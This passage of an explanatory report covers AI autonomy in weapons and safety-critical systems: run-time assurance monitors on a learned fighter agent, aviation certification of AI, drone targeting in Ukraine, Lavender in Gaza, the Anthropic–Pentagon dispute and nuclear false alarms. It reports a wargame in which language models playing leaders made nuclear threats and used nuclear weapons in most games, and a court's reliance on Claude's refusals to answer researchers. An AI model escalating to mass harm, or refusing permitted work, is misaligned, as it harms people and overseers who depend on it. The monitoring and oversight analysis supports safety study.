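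A human pilot, standing in for an AI agent, tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. In one test, the pilot pushed towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft crossed neither. In another, the pilot rolled hard towards a boundary for about 25 seconds while the system kept the aircraft flying parallel to it.

Singletary and colleagues describe all 14 tests as successful, which is slightly generous. With the limit set at 4g, the aircraft exceeded it by fractions of a g, because the controls responded in a more complicated way than the system's model assumed. That model treats the fighter as a single point and leaves out wind. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the floor while the pilot kept pushing, as control passed back and forth. A stronger backup would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority. (Singletary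 runs a company that sells this kind of software.)

Newer programmes aim to cover conditions that the dogfights did not. DARPA plans to study several agents fighting together with incomplete information in its AIR project, and the Air Force plans to use operational F-16s as test aircraft in its VENOM programme. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let a learned agent fly a Gripen E fighter in tests of longer-range combat, with a pilot aboard. Two prototypes of uncrewed American fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew later that year. Their makers advertise autonomy, but public accounts do not establish how much of the flight software is learned.

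### The approval route for civil aircraft

The same agents could not fly passengers under any approval process that exists today. The European regulator, EASA, sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) set out the levels in September for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. The examples here are only illustrations:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
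| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorting old incident reports |
| 1 | Helps a person understand or decide | Collision advice that a pilot assesses first |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | An agent flying beside a safety pilot |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | An uncrewed aircraft that nobody is watching |

EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role with training, alerts and a way to override the system. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It also suggests they ask who remains responsible for an action at the most automated level, but it does not answer that question itself.

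EASA's AI rules are still proposals. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA hopes to extend the framework later to parts of aviation that the Act does not name. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to work the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's September list of recent work does not include the second proposal, but it does include a new draft of EASA's technical guidance, from June 2026, which widens the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

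Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show that they comply. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and its American counterpart SAE have been writing a joint standard for this, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. The following June, ED-324 was still listed as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

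The draft's scope falls well short of a learned flight controller. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, explain that the draft and EASA's guidance at the time covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. This excludes controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as many of the dogfighting agents. Both documents were also limited to less serious failures, those classed as "minor" or "major".

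That second limit depends on classifying the severity of failures correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", so a learned version of MCAS would have met the limit.

The draft describes a W-shaped process for the networks it covers. Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. The W is two Vs in a row. In the first, developers specify, train and verify the network on ordinary computers. In the second, they turn it into aircraft software and check that this version behaves like the original.

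The aircraft's copy can differ from the trained network because computers round numbers and limit their size. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a signed 8-bit integer cannot exceed 127. Ariane 501 failed after a number exceeded a limit of this kind. Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French laboratory ONERA, propose a budget for such differences. Suppose a requirement allows an error of up to 1 metre, and the trained network is never off by more than 0.8 metres on its test data. The copy may then differ from the network by up to 0.2 metres, because the two errors together cannot exceed 1 metre. This ensures that the copy also meets the requirement on the test data, but not in situations that the data left out.

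The FAA is further from having detailed rules. Its 2024 roadmap on AI safety recommends starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. Continued learning would undermine most of the evidence described here. The roadmap also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because people and companies must remain accountable for it.

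### What rockets use today

As of October 2026, no public source documents a learned component in a flight-critical role on an operational launch vehicle. Companies publish little of their flight software, so this does not prove that none exists. But what they have described relies on rules and calculation:

- **Launch sequencing.** Computers check the engines against limits that engineers chose, as the Shuttle's did.
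- **Landing guidance.** In 2016 Lars Blackmore of SpaceX wrote that the Falcon 9 booster solves an optimisation problem during its descent. Its computer looks for a path to the landing site that respects the limits on fuel and thrust.
- **Flight termination.** The unit on board follows boundaries and other rules that engineers load before launch.

The booster's method is related to the model predictive control that ACORN uses for reactors. Its designers put the problem into a "convex" form, in which any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so the computer can find it quickly and reliably enough to use in flight. Researchers at the European Space Agency and elsewhere have trained networks to imitate such solutions because a network can produce an answer even faster. The extra speed is a weak reason to take on the problems of certifying a network for a booster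 that already lands dependably with conventional software.

Rockets would nonetheless be a natural place to try learned guidance, because flight termination already works much like a Simplex architecture. The guidance computer is the complex controller. The termination unit tracks where the rocket would fall, and its backup action is to destroy the rocket. A company could let a learned policy steer and leave the termination unit unchanged. People on the ground would keep most of their protection, though the company could lose a rocket and its payload each time the policy made a serious mistake. Any crew would need a way to escape before the unit destroyed the rocket.

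### Where there is no safe state

Run-time assurance depends on the vehicle having a safe state to switch to. Cars can stop, and aircraft can circle at a safe height until someone decides what to do. Hobbs and colleagues mention safe orbits as the equivalent for spacecraft. A climbing rocket has no such option, because it falls if its engines stop and leaves its planned path if they keep burning with the wrong steering.

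Landing is no easier, because an almost empty Falcon 9 booster can't hover. Even at its lowest setting, a single engine pushes harder than gravity pulls, so the booster has to reach zero speed just as it reaches the ground. For example, a booster falling at 100 metres a second and slowing by 10 metres a second every second needs 500 metres to stop. If the engine lights a tenth of a second late, 490 metres remain, and the booster hits the ground at about 14 metres a second unless the engine has thrust to spare. A monitor that detects the problem at that point has nothing better to switch to.

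SpaceX aims a returning booster at the water beside its landing site and moves the aim to the site only late in the descent, to keep a safe option open for as long as possible. In December 2018, a booster returning to Florida came down in the sea just offshore after a pump for its steering fins failed. The company lost the use of the booster, but nobody was hurt.

In a dogfight, a monitor can enforce a minimum height, a boundary and a g limit, but it has no manoeuvre that reliably keeps the aircraft from being shot down. The level turn that served as a backup in the 2024 tests might be the worst choice with an enemy close behind. An air force could let the agent fly nearer to the ground in combat than in training, but a commander would have to decide how much risk of a crash to accept to avoid a missile.

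A monitor also needs reliable sensors. On both the 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72, simple programs acted on false readings, and the program on the Qantas flight was itself a safeguard. If a learned controller and its monitor share a sensor, one fault can give both a false reading. Separate sensors reduce that risk, but designers must then decide, as they do in reactor protection, whether the monitor should act on one sensor's reading or wait for two to agree. Waiting has a further drawback here, because it uses up part of the time the monitor needs to stop.

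## How much do people still decide when weapons guide themselves?

The safety pilots in the X-62A could switch off its learned agent at any time. The operator of a small attack drone in Ukraine often loses that ability seconds before impact. In the attacks that outsiders have described in most detail, the operator still chose the target, and software flew only the last stretch. Some weapons can choose their own targets, though the public evidence that those using learned AI have killed anyone is weak. According to Israeli officers, people approved every target in Gaza but decided very little.

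### From heat seekers to image recognition

Homing missiles have steered themselves since the 1950s without any learned component. Most follow a rule called proportional navigation, which relies on something sailors know: if another ship gets closer but stays on the same bearing, the two will collide. The missile's seeker measures how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating, and the missile turns to stop the rotation:

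a = N × V × ω

Here a is the missile's sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which it closes on the target, ω is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, in radians a second, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Suppose the missile is closing at 800 metres a second and the line of sight is rotating at 0.01 radians (about half a degree) a second. With N set to 4, the missile accelerates sideways at 32 metres per second squared, a little over 3g. As the rotation slows, the turn becomes gentler.

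This rule requires the target's location but not its identity. Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards a hot spot, so a flare could lure them away from an aircraft's engine. The pilot had to recognise the aircraft as an enemy before launch.

Learned image recognition lets the weapon use a target's appearance. Developers train a network on labelled pictures until it can mark the vehicles and people in a video frame and score how well each fits its label. Once a person has chosen a target, the weapon can follow it by finding the best match in each new frame, so the operator doesn't have to track it by hand. The weapon can also search for a target that nobody has pointed out, such as anything labelled "tank" with a score above 0.8, which replaces some of the operator's judgement.

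CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington research institute, describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, that detects targets automatically and locks on from a kilometre away. It can identify tanks, infantry, minivans and civilian cars, among other things, but correctly identifying a minivan does not show who is inside.

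### One attack, step by step

Many Ukrainian drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies through a live video link. They are called first-person-view, or FPV, drones. CSIS describes an attack with VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems for them:

1. **Launch.** The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function and flies the drone towards the front.
2. **Search.** She looks for a target on the video, part of which appears enlarged in a corner of the screen. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, she can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through.
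3. **Lock.** Once she has confirmed a target by eye, she activates the lock, and the software takes over the flying.
4. **Loss of the link.** Russian forces protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. As the drone enters this zone, the pilot may lose contact.
5. **Final approach.** The drone follows the target and dives into it without further commands. If the link has survived, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance towards thinner armour.

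The pilot makes her last full decision when she locks on, and she cannot intervene once the link fails. A drone flying at 20 metres a second, an assumed but plausible speed, needs about 12 seconds to cross 250 metres of jamming. If a hill blocks the signal a kilometre from the target, she loses contact 50 seconds before impact. Even when the link works, pilots face delays of two to three seconds. A truck at 80 kilometres an hour travels 44 to 67 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by hand aims at a place the truck has already left.

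Soldiers have long used weapons they can't call back. An artillery shell may fly for half a minute, and nobody can stop it if a civilian walks into the area. But the shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, while a self-guided drone follows whatever its software treats as the target. If a military truck passes behind a barn and a similar civilian truck comes out, the drone may follow the civilian truck, and the pilot would then have caused an attack on someone they didn't choose.

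### What the hit rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, because the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the success rate, which is about eight at 12% and between one and two at 75%. Front-line operators told CSIS researchers that small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed in 10 to 15% of missions, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%.

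These figures come from interviews with people who make, buy or fly the drones, and the manufacturers have an interest in good results. A fair comparison would use similar pilots against similar targets under the same jamming. If units gave the new drones to their best pilots first, part of the improvement came from the pilots' skill.

Drone pilots disagree about how well AI guidance works. One in the Kharkiv region said that without it he could not have hit what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report. Another, whose unit had tested such a system, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against vehicles moving over rough ground.

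CSIS also uses a loose definition of a hit. Crews expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit the tank but may miss the weak spot. A drone that reaches 75% of its targets also reaches about 75% of those its operator has misidentified, and none of these figures measures how often operators locked onto the wrong thing.

### Has a learned weapon chosen its own target?

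US Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone that guides itself to a truck its pilot has selected does not meet that definition. Some much older weapons do, including Phalanx, which can search for targets and fire on its own, and Patriot in the automatic mode that Scharre blames for the death of a US Navy pilot in 2003. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. These weapons use fixed rules to recognise speed, course or radio signals. Image recognition adds trucks and people to the possible targets.

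The best-known claim about a weapon guided by learned AI comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which covered fighting between the government's forces and those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the disputed passage. According to the passage, drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and convoys, and the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator.

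The word "or" leaves open which weapon made any given attack, and a weapon programmed to work without a link may still have had an operator that day. Many journalists nonetheless took this as the first time a machine had killed people autonomously. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can fly autonomously or under manual control. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Another passage does mention "significant casualties" among troops whom both kinds of weapon were harassing, so the claim has some basis. According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the manufacturer, which had a commercial and legal interest in the denial, said the drone could not strike autonomously.

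There are far more cases from Ukraine, but they are no easier to classify. CSIS judged that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield and that people still decided whether to attack. The Russian side was similar in 2025. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, said it could strike on its own after operators had determined the target.

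The Hornet may have changed this in 2026. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes it as a polystyrene drone with a two-metre wingspan that costs about $6,000 and hits at up to 200 kilometres an hour. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Both claims come from one unnamed defence source. Her publisher, the defence analysts Janes, also says the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

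That describes what the drone can do. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, writes that Hornets home in "semi-autonomously", and "AI targeting" could mean that the software put a box around a truck and a person accepted it as the target. Ten thousand drones in three months is about 110 a day, few enough for human operators to choose each target. Rozouvan also cites a Russian security source who told the state agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones fly to their targets autonomously along programmed routes. But an officer may have chosen the target, such as a refinery, a week before the flight.

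Some Hornets may well have chosen their own targets, given how many Ukraine has launched and how strong its reason is to keep attacking through jamming. Public reports do not establish that any did. In November 2026, just before UN talks on such weapons, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and the Stop Killer Robots campaign pointed to growing reports of testing and deployment, but they named no specific attack in their statement. Video from the drone, marked with the times when the operator last sent a command and the software fixed on its target, would show which of them chose the target, but an army at war has little reason to release it.

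### Lavender and the 20-second approval

People can formally choose a weapon's targets and still have little to decide. Abraham's *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, describes software that recommended people for the army to kill in Gaza. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with such systems during the war.

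By their account, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. The officers did not fully list what raised a score, but Abraham cites a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, that describes a similar system without naming Lavender. The book's examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing address. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. A third, the Gospel, recommended buildings.

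The army rejected this account. The IDF, as Israel's army is known, answered in a statement to the Guardian:

| Claim | Who made it | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | It is "simply a database", not a list of people eligible for attack |
| It was right about 90% of the time | Officers describing a manual check of several hundred names | The army uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist |
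| An approval took about 20 seconds | One officer, "B." | Directives require analysts to examine each target independently |
| Junior suspects got only unguided bombs | Three officers | A clear majority of munitions are precision-guided, and crews can drop others accurately |

The Guardian also published these accounts, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared them with it, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. They said the army began to accept Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior suspects had stopped after a week or two.

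Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranked people by their likeness to known militants. The lecturer said the army had used it in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The footage makes it hard to believe the army's claim that it had only a database, but it does not support B.'s figure of 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

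If the officers are right, an error rate of 10% on 37,000 names means 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not necessarily killed, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list. The true number of errors could be higher. B. said the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, and a lower threshold adds names that the software scored lower. If 90% of the first 20,000 names were correct but only 70% of the next 17,000 were, about 7,100 of the 37,000 would be wrong.

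B. said he used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, because the two groups have no women in their military wings. He often did this by listening to a voice. He said the most common mistake arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check could not catch that mistake. If ten of 100 names are wrong and two of those ten are women, the check removes those two and leaves eight errors among 98 names.

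An officer in this position can refuse a name, but he has little else that control requires. He can't see why the software gave the score, and he has no time to find out. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts; at half an hour each, he would need more than 2,300 shifts. The officers said they were instructed to treat the output much like an order and did not have to examine the raw intelligence. B. said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval", but an approval still puts the officer's name to the attack.

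The people above him had more control. Someone accepted a 10% error rate, moved the threshold and, according to two of the officers, allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. People made those decisions, and they didn't have to make them in 20 seconds. Lower-ranking people could also make serious decisions. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell.

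Two of Abraham's sources defended the method. One, B., trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The other said that in wartime nobody can investigate every junior suspect. B. has a point about grief and anger, but an army can keep them out of its decisions and still check the intelligence. The other source assumed that the army had to attack all those people, but attacking them was a choice.

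### Does precision spare civilians?

Israel's military said that the Gospel helped it find enemy targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Guided weapons can reduce civilian deaths because they miss less often, and because a bomb that lands within five metres of its aim point can be smaller than one that may land 50 metres away. But guidance improves only the aim, so an accurate bomb will still kill the wrong family if the target was located through a phone that now belongs to the suspect's brother.

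Faster targeting can also cancel the benefit:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

If an army makes 100 strikes that kill six civilians each, 600 civilians die. If new software halves the deaths per strike but also finds enough targets for 400 strikes, 1,200 die. OPB reported that Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in roughly the first two months of the war, and RUSI's analyst thought the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.

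To test the argument that precision spares civilians, investigators would need a record of every strike: the intended target and the evidence against him, whether software had proposed him, how many civilians officers expected to kill, the weapon they used, and an independent account of who died. They could then compare strikes with and without the software against similar targets, in equally crowded places and under the same limit on civilian deaths. If the argument is right, fewer civilians should die for each fighter killed. If precision is also supposed to spare civilians over the whole war, total civilian deaths should fall too.

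The available data fall well short of this. Common Dreams reports that a classified Israeli database, obtained by +972 and the Guardian, listed about 8,900 militants whom Israel believed it had killed by May 2025, which implies that at least 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That percentage is strong evidence against any claim that modern targeting had kept the share of civilian deaths low. It does not show how much the software contributed, because it also reflects the choice of targets, the limits on civilian deaths and the use of unguided bombs. It also appears to count every dead person missing from the army's list as a civilian, although some may have been fighters the army had not identified.

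### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its Claude models in mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive refused to allow either use in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might become so, but he considered today's most advanced AI "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the department had insisted on "any lawful use" and had turned down an offer of joint research on reliability.

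In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it keep Claude out of military contracts. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, defended the designation on CNBC in November. He said Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview by the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement, which also said the military already used Claude for operational planning.

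In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public comments, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms. That claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

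Other suppliers were more willing to agree. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had terms with the Pentagon for classified systems.

The dispute has little to do with the software that steers a drone into a truck. One Ukrainian company's guidance module runs small networks trained for that job and costs $50 to $100, including the camera. A model like Claude would more plausibly help choose targets or direct many weapons at once, which would make its role more like Lavender's than VGI-9's.

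Both sides base their case on reliability. Anthropic worries that a model will attack the wrong target, while the department worries that it will refuse when a commander needs it. Amodei's statement gives no failure rate for the first risk. As evidence of the second, the court relied partly on individual refusals that Anthropic had later resolved, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

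## Could software start a nuclear launch?

No public evidence shows that any country lets software order a nuclear launch with nobody involved. Software could still cause one by giving a false warning that people believe, and American and Soviet computers gave several false warnings between 1979 and 1983. A president deciding how to answer a reported missile attack would have only a few minutes more than the Israeli officer who said he approved targets in 20 seconds.

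### From satellite to launch crew

The American chain is the best documented. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described it to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after two false alarms that June. The table combines their account with warning times from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The scenario is an attack from Soviet territory with missiles that take about 30 minutes to arrive.

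| Link | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Detect the heat of the rocket motors | 25 to 30 minutes before impact |
| Ground radars | Track the missiles themselves | About 15 minutes before impact |
| Command posts | Officers compare the data and consult more senior people | A few minutes |
| President | Decides whether to retaliate | Three to seven minutes |
| Launch crews | Check that the order is genuine and turn their keys | A few minutes |

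Suppose the president takes seven minutes to decide and the crews need four to launch. If officers wait for the radars to confirm the satellites' report, they have only four minutes left to assess the attack before American missiles must leave their silos. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner, and the radars of the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of them. The president's decision alone could take all of that time.

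Computers already compare the heat that satellites detect with records of earlier launches, combine the data and send the results to the command posts. People then judge whether the threat is real. Computers have done similar initial processing in air defence since SAGE.

Developers now want learned software to help with that judgement. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans a program to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss. In 2024 the manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors. Such software would affect what officers believe when they advise the president, but it would not order a launch.

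The Pentagon does not seem to be treating nuclear uses of AI as urgent. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work.

### A simulated attack and a failed chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. One of the posts was at NORAD, the US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado that processes missile warnings. Software that simulated an attack had been testing NORAD's computers, and its output had reached the live displays. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

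The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Whatever the cause, officers had good reason to doubt the warning. Radar sites reported no incoming missiles, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed an attack either, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the separate test centre that NORAD later built to keep test data out of the live system.

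NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described a false alarm to President Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 3 June a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed two incoming missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes the command sent bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed. The alert lasted about half an hour. Three days later NORAD tried to reproduce the fault and succeeded, and the bomber crews started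 their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts rejected the data of 3 June within minutes, for three reasons:

1. The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
2. The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
3. Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Officers could make the first check because some sensors sent their readings directly to each command post, bypassing the faulty equipment. NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles, but its staff had no display of what they were sending to everyone else. They later got one, and NORAD changed the format of the test message.

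Accounts disagree about which false alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. By his own account, retold by the former defence secretary Robert Gates, he was a minute from calling Carter about a reported 2,200 missiles when an aide rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The time of the call fits June better, because he was woken at three in the morning and the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, whereas PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. But Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, which fits November.

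Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people judged the data at every step. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this kind of confidence was excessive. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with the alarm. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

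In June 1980, disagreement between the displays revealed the fault. A learned program that merged all the sensor readings into a single threat score could hide such a disagreement, and automation bias would make the score hard to question. Designers could reduce this danger by keeping the separate readings on the screen.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles, according to UPI (2019). Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He could not have launched anything himself, but his report would have shaped what they believed.

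Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and the computer showed five. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not detected anything. He said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. Investigators eventually attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov had weaker evidence than the Americans had in 1980. Ground radars cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so their failure to detect any in the first minutes proved little. His best argument relied on an assumption about American strategy, and that same assumption would have suggested a real attack if the fault had shown 200 missiles.

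### Why a very accurate alarm is usually false

American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and none of the threats was an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector examines 100 such events a year, and that the chance of a real attack is 1% a year. One event in 10,000 is then an attack. Suppose also that the detector catches every attack and wrongly raises the alarm for only one harmless event in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

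P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

Ten of every eleven alarms would be false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events. Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, although they had far more real missiles to detect.

A second detector helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rate and also raises the alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 99%. But if a common cause makes it repeat one in ten of the first detector's false alarms, the chance is only 50%. Two learned programs trained on the same data might well share errors in this way.

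The chance that an alarm is real also depends on politics. If a crisis makes any given event 100 times more likely to be an attack, a single alarm from the same detector has a 91% chance of being real. The detector gives as many false alarms as before, but officers now have good reason to believe them.

Better software can reduce the error rate, and developers have plenty of launch data to learn from. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*, the warning centre received data on up to 600 real launches a year under General John Piotrowski. None was a nuclear attack on the United States, so developers would have to invent examples of one. Agahi also notes that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat.

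### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a response. In the 1980s their engineers built Perimeter, a system for retaliating anyway. The National Security Archive and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) describe roughly this sequence:

1. Leaders switch the system on during a crisis.
2. It checks for nuclear explosions and for contact with political and military leaders.
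3. If it detects explosions and cannot make contact, a few officers in a deep bunker receive the authority to launch.
4. If they decide to retaliate, they fire special command rockets.
5. The rockets fly over the country and transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

Machines handled almost everything except the fourth step. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. But the officers in the bunker would have had little information beyond what the system gave them and no superior to ask. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command and former missile launch officer, was uneasy that so few people, surrounded by so much automation, had this power. Russia's missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its current design is secret.

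The case for such a system starts from the attacker's calculation. An attack is irrational if

q × C > G

where q is the chance of retaliation, C is the damage it would do and G is what the attacker hopes to gain. Killing the other side's leaders lowers q, and an automatic response raises it again. Leaders who know that retaliation is assured can also afford to wait when a warning is doubtful. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it on those grounds. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own, because newer missiles left a president too little time.

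Critics reply that missile submarines already make retaliation likely, since an attacker cannot easily find them all. A secret system like Perimeter also cannot deter anyone who has not heard of it. Above all, an automatic system that launches on a false alarm starts the war it was supposed to prevent. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and automation halves it. Automation then prevents one war every 2,000 years on average, so it must launch by mistake less often than that. To show this with 99% confidence, engineers would have to run it for about 9,200 years without a mistaken launch.

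Perimeter reduced the danger by requiring both explosions and lost contact, which a failed chip could hardly imitate by itself. An American system designed to respond before incoming missiles landed would have to act on warnings alone. Advocates think automation is most necessary in this situation, but the case for it is weakest here because such warnings have repeatedly been wrong.

### Language models in simulated crises

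Researchers have begun to test how language models behave as national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. On each turn they chose an action from a numbered scale. Nuclear threats began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of all-out nuclear war at 850. All-out nuclear war was 1,000. The game could randomly raise an action above the level the model had chosen.

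All the models made nuclear threats. They used nuclear weapons less readily, but New Scientist reported that at least one side did so in 95% of the 21 games. All-out war was rare, and in both cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the model had chosen a lower step (950 in one game and 725 in the other), which the random mechanism raised to 1,000. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

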